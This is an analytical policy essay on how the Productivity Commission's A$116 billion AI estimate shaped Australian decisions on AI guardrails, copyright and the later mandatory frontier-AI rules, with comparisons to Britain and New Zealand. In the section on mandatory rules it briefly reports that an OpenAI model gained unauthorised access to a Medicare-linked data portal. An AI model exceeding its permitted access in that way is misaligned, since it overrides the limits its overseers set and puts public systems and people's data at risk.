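The Australian Government welcomed the Productivity Commission's estimate that AI would add A$116 billion to the economy, but there is little sign that it changed the government's main decisions. The government had paused its plan for binding AI rules months before the Commission published the estimate. It rejected a copyright change that the Commission had floated in the same report, and in 2026 it announced new mandatory rules although the estimate had not changed. The figure has had more influence on public debate, where journalists have treated AI's total value as the amount that regulating it would cost.

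### The call for a pause

In September 2024, when Ed Husic was industry minister, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or use AI in high-risk settings. The guardrails included duties to test models, plan for risks and be open about data. A voluntary version already existed, and many large companies said they followed something similar.

When the Productivity Commission announced its interim report on 5 August 2025, it said AI would likely add more than A$116 billion to economic activity over the next decade. In the same announcement, commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI could limit "a potentially enormous growth opportunity". The report advised the government to stop work on the mandatory guardrails until agencies had reviewed where existing law failed to cover AI.

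The Commission wanted agencies to fix any gaps by amending existing laws or writing technology-neutral ones, which prohibit a harm however someone causes it. Parliament had done this in 2024, when it criminalised sharing real or fake sexual images of people without their consent. The law covers AI deepfakes without defining AI. The Commission wanted AI-specific rules only where neither approach could deal with the harm.

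In its final report, the Productivity Commission objected that the guardrails did not account for existing law, so a maker of medical devices might have to prove the same thing twice. They also treated every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high risk, which could include ChatGPT and Claude. And they regulated firms' procedures, even though a firm can follow a procedure perfectly and still cause harm. These objections are reasonable, but they would be just as strong if AI were worth a quarter of the estimated A$116 billion.

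Business groups generally supported a delay, while unions, child-safety organisations and digital rights groups wanted dedicated AI laws. Digital Rights Watch's *Productivity Commission promotes big tech’s regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) accused the Commission of having "swallowed the AI marketing hype". Some journalists treated the figure as conditional on the government following the advice, although the Commission's estimate contains no such condition. SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'*, for example, reported that AI could add A$116 billion "but only if the government avoids stifling the technology".

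### From AI's value to the cost of a rule

The Commission could not estimate the effect of AI reforms directly and offered the A$116 billion figure only as a benchmark. The table shows what the Commission's formula gives if a rule raises or lowers the adoption rate from the assumed 70% and nothing else changes.

| Adoption rate with the new rule | Change in GDP a year |
|---|---|
| 60% | A$17 billion lower |
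| 65% | A$8 billion lower |
| 69% | A$1.7 billion lower |
| 70% | none |
| 72% | A$3.3 billion higher |
| 75% | A$8 billion higher |

The cost depends largely on how many uses of AI a rule covers. Suppose high-risk settings account for a tenth of the gain from AI, and the guardrails deter a fifth of the uses in those settings. The country loses 2% of A$116 billion, or about A$2.3 billion a year. If the rules instead cover every use of a general-purpose model and deter a fifth of all uses, the loss is A$23 billion. Of the Commission's objections, the one to the technical threshold therefore matters most for productivity. The government could have addressed it by narrowing the definition of high risk, without pausing the whole plan.

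These amounts overstate what Australians would lose, because they include the return on extra capital. If we count only the MFP gain, a fall in adoption from 70% to 65% costs about A$4.4 billion a year instead of A$8 billion. Rules that add costs also tend to deter uses that were barely worthwhile, which contribute less than the average.

A government then has to weigh the loss against the harm that the rule prevents. Davis and colleagues feared scam losses of A$500 million a year. A rule that prevented half of them would save A$250 million a year, which would justify a fall in adoption of about 0.3 percentage points on the MFP measure. Preventing wrongful decisions about jobs, loans or medical treatment could be worth more, but those harms are harder to price.

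The Commission's closest evidence on the cost of a rule comes from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. These studies found that European firms cut their data storage by 26% relative to American firms, venture investment in technology fell by 24%, and the number of new apps halved. If Australian AI rules reduced adoption by 26%, the yearly loss would be A$30 billion.

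But the GDPR covers almost every firm that holds personal data, while the guardrails were meant for high-risk uses. The studies show that a broad law can be expensive, but they can't supply the missing cost estimate for the guardrails. The GDPR was also partly meant to make firms store less personal data, so not all of that reduction should count as a cost. The Commission itself notes that most of the studies cover only the short term and that firms may have adapted since.

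### Would clear rules raise adoption?

The bottom rows of the table are also possible. *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework* (Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms invest more when they know what the rules will be. The e61 Institute, an economic research group, produced the paper jointly with the Human Technology Institute, where Davis and colleagues work. Using AI well often means retraining staff and redesigning work, and a firm can't recover what it spends on this if the law changes, so it is often better off waiting when the law is unclear.

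A rule that costs money to follow can still increase investment if it removes the risk of a later ban. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that costs A$10 million and would bring in A$12 million. If there is a one-in-four chance that a later law will ban the system before it earns anything, the expected return is A$9 million, and the hospital does not buy it. If the government instead permits the system on conditions that cost A$1 million to meet, the return is a certain A$11 million, and the hospital buys it.

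Firms told the Commission much the same. An industry association described a "wait-and-see" effect, and the accounting software company MYOB wanted to know what would happen to the guardrails and who would be legally responsible for AI. The health company Montu feared excessive regulation but said that having no clear rules "creates risks of its own". These complaints show that uncertainty about the guardrails was a problem, but not whether it would have been better to resolve it by dropping the guardrails or by passing them.

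The Commission replied that broad new rules would probably increase uncertainty, because courts would have to interpret them and they would overlap with laws that firms already understood. The Human Technology Institute had proposed a quick review of the gaps alongside the work on guardrails, but the Commission thought officials would end up designing the guardrails before they knew what needed fixing. Other researchers told the inquiry that AI is so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply to it without a dedicated act. The Commission accepted that guardrails might settle some disputes about who is liable, but considered a single set of duties too rigid to settle them all.

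Brennan and colleagues agree with the Commission more than their exchange suggests. Both prefer technology-neutral law and think that detailed AI rules like Europe's could become inflexible as the technology changes. The main difference is that Brennan and colleagues stress the harm of leaving policy undecided. If the federal government does nothing, states may pass conflicting laws, as several have begun to do on workplace surveillance. Brennan and colleagues rely largely on research about economic and political uncertainty in general, which supports their claim that indecision does harm but does not show how much.

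A pause also has a cost if it keeps firms waiting. If the gain from AI builds up in ten equal yearly steps, and uncertainty makes the firms responsible for a tenth of it start a year late, Australia loses about A$1.2 billion a year for ten years. The Commission's advice therefore depends on agencies finishing their reviews quickly, which the Commission urged them to do.

By December 2025, the health department, Treasury and the medicines regulator had completed reviews. The medicines regulator found its law "largely appropriate" for AI, though terms such as "manufacturer" might need clarifying. Treasury found a similar problem in consumer law. Amending definitions costs firms very little, which supports the Commission's view that existing law was the right place to start. The financial regulators were watching AI but had not announced public reviews.

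### Why did the government drop the guardrails?

The government was backing away from the guardrails before the Commission published its estimate. Riley reported the pause in *Husic's AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump* while Husic was still minister, and attributed it to the Trump administration's move in the opposite direction. Husic lost the job after the May 2025 election. On 14 June, seven weeks before the interim report, Read and Coorey (2025) wrote in The Australian Financial Review that the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had backed light-touch regulation and wanted to focus on productivity.

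Panichi (2025) reported in *Australia will find a 'middle path' on AI regulation, senior minister says* that Chalmers was also calling for a "middle path" on AI by the end of July. He repeated the phrase on television the day after the interim report came out, in Treasury's *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, 7.30, ABC* (2025). He said the government was still deciding whether it needed a separate AI act, and that it wanted as much regulation as necessary to protect people and as little as possible to encourage innovation. He had held broadly the same position before he could cite the A$116 billion figure to support it.

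The Commission's report affected the argument inside the government. Labor members of parliament were divided over an AI act, and Startup Daily (2025) reported that tensions had grown since the Commission called for such laws to be a last resort. Later in August, Chalmers said the government would review gaps in the law before considering a separate act, which was the order the Commission had recommended. But InnovationAus' *News Wrap* pointed out that the review seemed to continue two years of similar work under Husic. The Commission probably helped ministers who already wanted to wait.

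The Australian government confirmed the change in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relied on existing law. The plan's chapter on risk, *Keep Australians safe*, says that Australia already has strong protections and that the government "continues to assess the suitability of existing laws". Tim Ayres, who had replaced Husic as industry minister, defended the approach in an interview, saying "our laws apply now". He also pointed to a new AI Safety Institute, which would look for emerging risks.

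Only the Commission's interim report was available in time to influence the plan. The final report, in which the Commission welcomes the plan, came out later, on 19 December, according to Copyright Agency's *Productivity Commission reports released* (2025).

Husic has instead blamed American pressure. "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump," he told the current affairs programme Four Corners, as ABC News (2026) reported. He said the government was already under attack from Trump and Elon Musk over its social media laws. Husic had lost his job and his policy, so he is hardly neutral, but Riley had reported the same cause at the time. American pressure and a Treasurer who already favoured light regulation are enough to explain the decision, though the Commission's estimate made it easier to defend.

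### The copyright exception

To train a model, a developer has to copy books, articles, images and web pages. Australian law requires permission for this, even if the developer never publishes the copies. A text and data mining exception would remove the requirement. Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, argued that without an exception, AI companies would train and host their models elsewhere.

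The Commission raised the idea in its interim report but did not endorse it. According to Copyright Agency's *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025), the Commission asked whether Australia should introduce an exception, and what the costs, benefits and conditions would be. Chalmers said the next day that the government had no plans to weaken copyright. In October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled the exception out.

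The A$116 billion estimate covers the value of using AI, not training models, so the government could not have used it to work out what an exception was worth. An exception would add to the estimate only if locally trained models turned out to be much better for Australian work. The Commission agreed that most of Australia's benefit would come from using AI.

A separate estimate of the gain from training would have to start with investment. The Commission found no economic modelling of the effect on investment in Australia, but a British study estimated that a commercial exception would raise investment in related activities by £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion. Scaled to Australia's economy, that is very roughly A$0.8 billion to A$1.7 billion. Even if all of this were a net gain, it would be at most about 1.5% of the A$116 billion. Australia might gain more than Britain did in the estimate, because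 Britain already had an exception for non-commercial research. But it might also gain less, since developers could still go elsewhere because of electricity costs and a shortage of skilled staff.

In its final report, the Commission called an exception premature and advised three years of monitoring, followed by an independent review if the problems remained. It reasoned that developers can already buy licences from publishers, record companies and news organisations, and that an exception could destroy those markets as they form. The rest of the web is what developers need most, but it is much harder to license because hundreds of millions of sites have owners who are hard to find and whose work is worth almost nothing individually. One free archive of web pages supplies an estimated 70% to 90% of the training text for many language models.

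A compromise exception limited to the open web would be hard to apply, because a newspaper article can be in print and online at the same time, and the law has no clear way to separate the two. The European Union lets copyright owners opt out of its exception but has no standard way to do it, so owners can't tell whether their opt-out worked or developers whether they may use a work.

The Commission's best argument for waiting is that an exception would be hard to reverse. Parliament could repeal it, but that would not undo the training already done under it. Waiting might also do little harm, because American courts are still deciding how much training US law allows. If they require licences in most cases, Australia will become a more attractive place to train models even if its own law stays the same.

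The wait does create problems for some researchers. CSIRO, the national science agency, told the inquiry that the existing research exception was too uncertain for AI projects to rely on. The government could clarify that exception separately, but scientific work often has commercial uses later, which makes it hard to draw the boundary between research and commercial use.

Ministers took a firmer position on copyright than the Commission did, and they took it earlier. They have since moved further towards creators. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still ruled out an exception in July 2026, and that the government was consulting on whether creators needed stronger rights. In November the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended a way to make developers pay for the works they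 train on, with penalties for those that refuse, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. If the government agrees, it will have changed the law well before the Commission's three years end.

### Mandatory rules return

Albanese's speech of 15 July 2026 also reversed much of the National AI Plan's approach to regulation. Baker McKenzie describes the change as a move from voluntary guidance and targeted amendments to a single national framework, with legislation due in early 2027. A new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department will coordinate the standards, which cover large data centres, creators' rights and responsible use. Asked about the speech in another interview, Ayres said it was "time to move to make those standards mandatory", referring to the data centre expectations the government had published in March.

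Five days later the government listed its priorities for protecting consumers. They include a legal duty on AI companies to prevent foreseeable harm, stronger privacy law, safer use of AI at work, and rules for automated decisions by federal agencies. The government will also review protections for shoppers against prices based on surveillance and against AI agents that buy on their behalf. Several of these priorities would change general law in the way the Commission preferred, so the return to regulation is consistent with some of its advice.

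The strictest rules followed a security breach in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The public did not learn of the breach until September. In October the parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese to recommend that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

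On 10 November Albanese announced binding safety and security standards for developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models, and a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies will have to let outsiders evaluate their models, keep the models secure during development and use, and report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the measures as a response to the breach, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also links them to wider unease about hacking by AI.

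The expected benefits of AI had not fallen in the meantime. The Commission's chair was still using its A$116 billion estimate in June, and Treasury's September analysis was optimistic about AI. If the estimate had been the main reason for avoiding AI-specific rules in 2025, it should have been as good a reason in 2026. But the evidence of harm had changed, and the Commission's estimate leaves out harm.

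The new safeguards should have little effect on adoption, because they apply to a few developers, not to the thousands of firms that use their products. Suppose compliance costs the developers A$50 million a year and they pass all of it on to Australians, who spend A$5 billion to A$8 billion a year on AI. Prices would rise by 1% at most. A bigger risk is that developers release models later in Australia. If every improvement arrived three months late, the country would lose about A$2.9 billion a year while the productivity gain from AI was still growing.

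They may also pass the Commission's own test for AI-specific rules. If a company's model breaks into a government system and the company does not tell the public for three months, that exposes a gap in existing law. A general law on hacking does not by itself require anyone to evaluate a model before release. The guardrails would have covered much more, including ordinary firms' use of AI in areas such as hiring and health.

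As recently as May, the government had defended having no single AI regulator. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that AI would spread to "every single part of our economy" and that existing agencies should deal with its risks, according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). He was responding to a Tech Policy Design Institute report that found regulation could increase AI adoption. A regulator for frontier developers is compatible with his argument, since other agencies can still oversee how firms use AI.

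### Public money

The government has spent little on AI compared with the benefits it hopes for. The 2024–25 budget provided just under A$40 million over five years, or about A$8 million a year, for the safe and responsible use of AI, including the reviews of existing law. The National AI Plan later put A$29.9 million into the AI Safety Institute. Neither amount has an obvious connection to the Commission's estimate of A$116 billion, which came more than a year after the budget.

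The Commission's formula makes almost any programme to encourage adoption look worthwhile. Under the formula, each extra percentage point of adoption is worth about A$1.7 billion a year, so a programme costing A$100 million a year would cover its cost in GDP by raising adoption by only 0.06 points. To judge whether it had done so, the government would have to know how many firms adopted AI because of the programme. If most of the firms it helped would have adopted AI anyway, adoption would hardly change. Estimating the effect of a rule involves the same problem, and a government that ignores it will tend to spend too much on AI and regulate it too little.

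Public money is most likely to make a difference in small businesses. In early 2025, 82% of Australian firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33% of those with fewer than five. According to Dynamic Business, the parliamentary committee found that small and medium-sized firms wanted to use AI more but lacked the money and capacity, and it recommended practical help and awareness campaigns. The government could test the practical help cheaply by offering it to a random half of the firms that apply and comparing their output with the other half's.

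Government documents now often mention productivity even when they give no figure. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to a Senate inquiry on 1 April, about 16 months after the inquiry's final report. The response compares AI with electricity and the internet, and says AI can "reshape productivity, business models and public services". That comparison is a reason to take AI seriously, but it does not help anyone choose between spending programmes.

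### Britain's £47 billion and New Zealand's NZ$76 billion

The British government used a headline figure more directly. In January 2025 it announced its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and said that AI could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year to Britain over a decade. The figure is based on an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, and it depends on Britain fully embracing AI and realising the gains in full.

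The figure of £47 billion a year, about 1.6% of the British economy, appears to be the amount added each year on top of the previous year's gain. The underlying assumption is that productivity grows 1.5 percentage points faster for ten years, which would leave output about 16% higher. In an economy of about £2.9 trillion, that is roughly £465 billion a year by the end of the decade, and a tenth of it is about £47 billion. The average extra output over the decade would be about £250 billion a year, more than five times the £47 billion figure.

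The government used the £47 billion figure to promote the whole plan, and agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations. These included growth zones with faster approval for data centres, a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, and copyright rules for text and data mining at least as favourable as Europe's. The figure is the most that AI as a whole might add, so it doesn't measure the value of any of these recommendations. For the copyright proposal, the estimate of £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion in extra investment is far more relevant. Creators strongly opposed that proposal, and its future was still uncertain at the end of 2025.

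Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, was much more cautious. Ten months after the announcement, it thought AI might add at most about half of the IMF's upper estimate, and it left most of that out of its budget forecast. The government therefore had to set taxes using a lower assumption about AI than the one it had used to promote its plan.

When New Zealand's government published its first AI strategy in July 2025, it said generative AI could add NZ$76 billion, or more than 15%, to GDP by 2038. The estimate comes from a report by the consulting firm Accenture for Microsoft, which sells AI. The strategy favours light-touch regulation under existing law, much as Australia's National AI Plan did five months later.

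| Headline figure | Where it came from | Implied gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| A$116 billion | the Productivity Commission's own calculation | 4.3% after ten years |
| £47 billion a year | the British government, from the IMF's upper estimate | about 16% after ten years |
| NZ$76 billion | Accenture, for Microsoft | more than 15% by 2038 |

Australia's figure is the most cautious of the three and the only one for which an official body chose and published the inputs itself. New Zealand's figure is hard to reconcile with its Treasury's long-run assumption that productivity will grow by 0.9% a year. At that rate, output per hour would rise by about 12% between 2025 and 2038 from all sources combined, which is less than the strategy's forecast of what generative AI alone will add to GDP.
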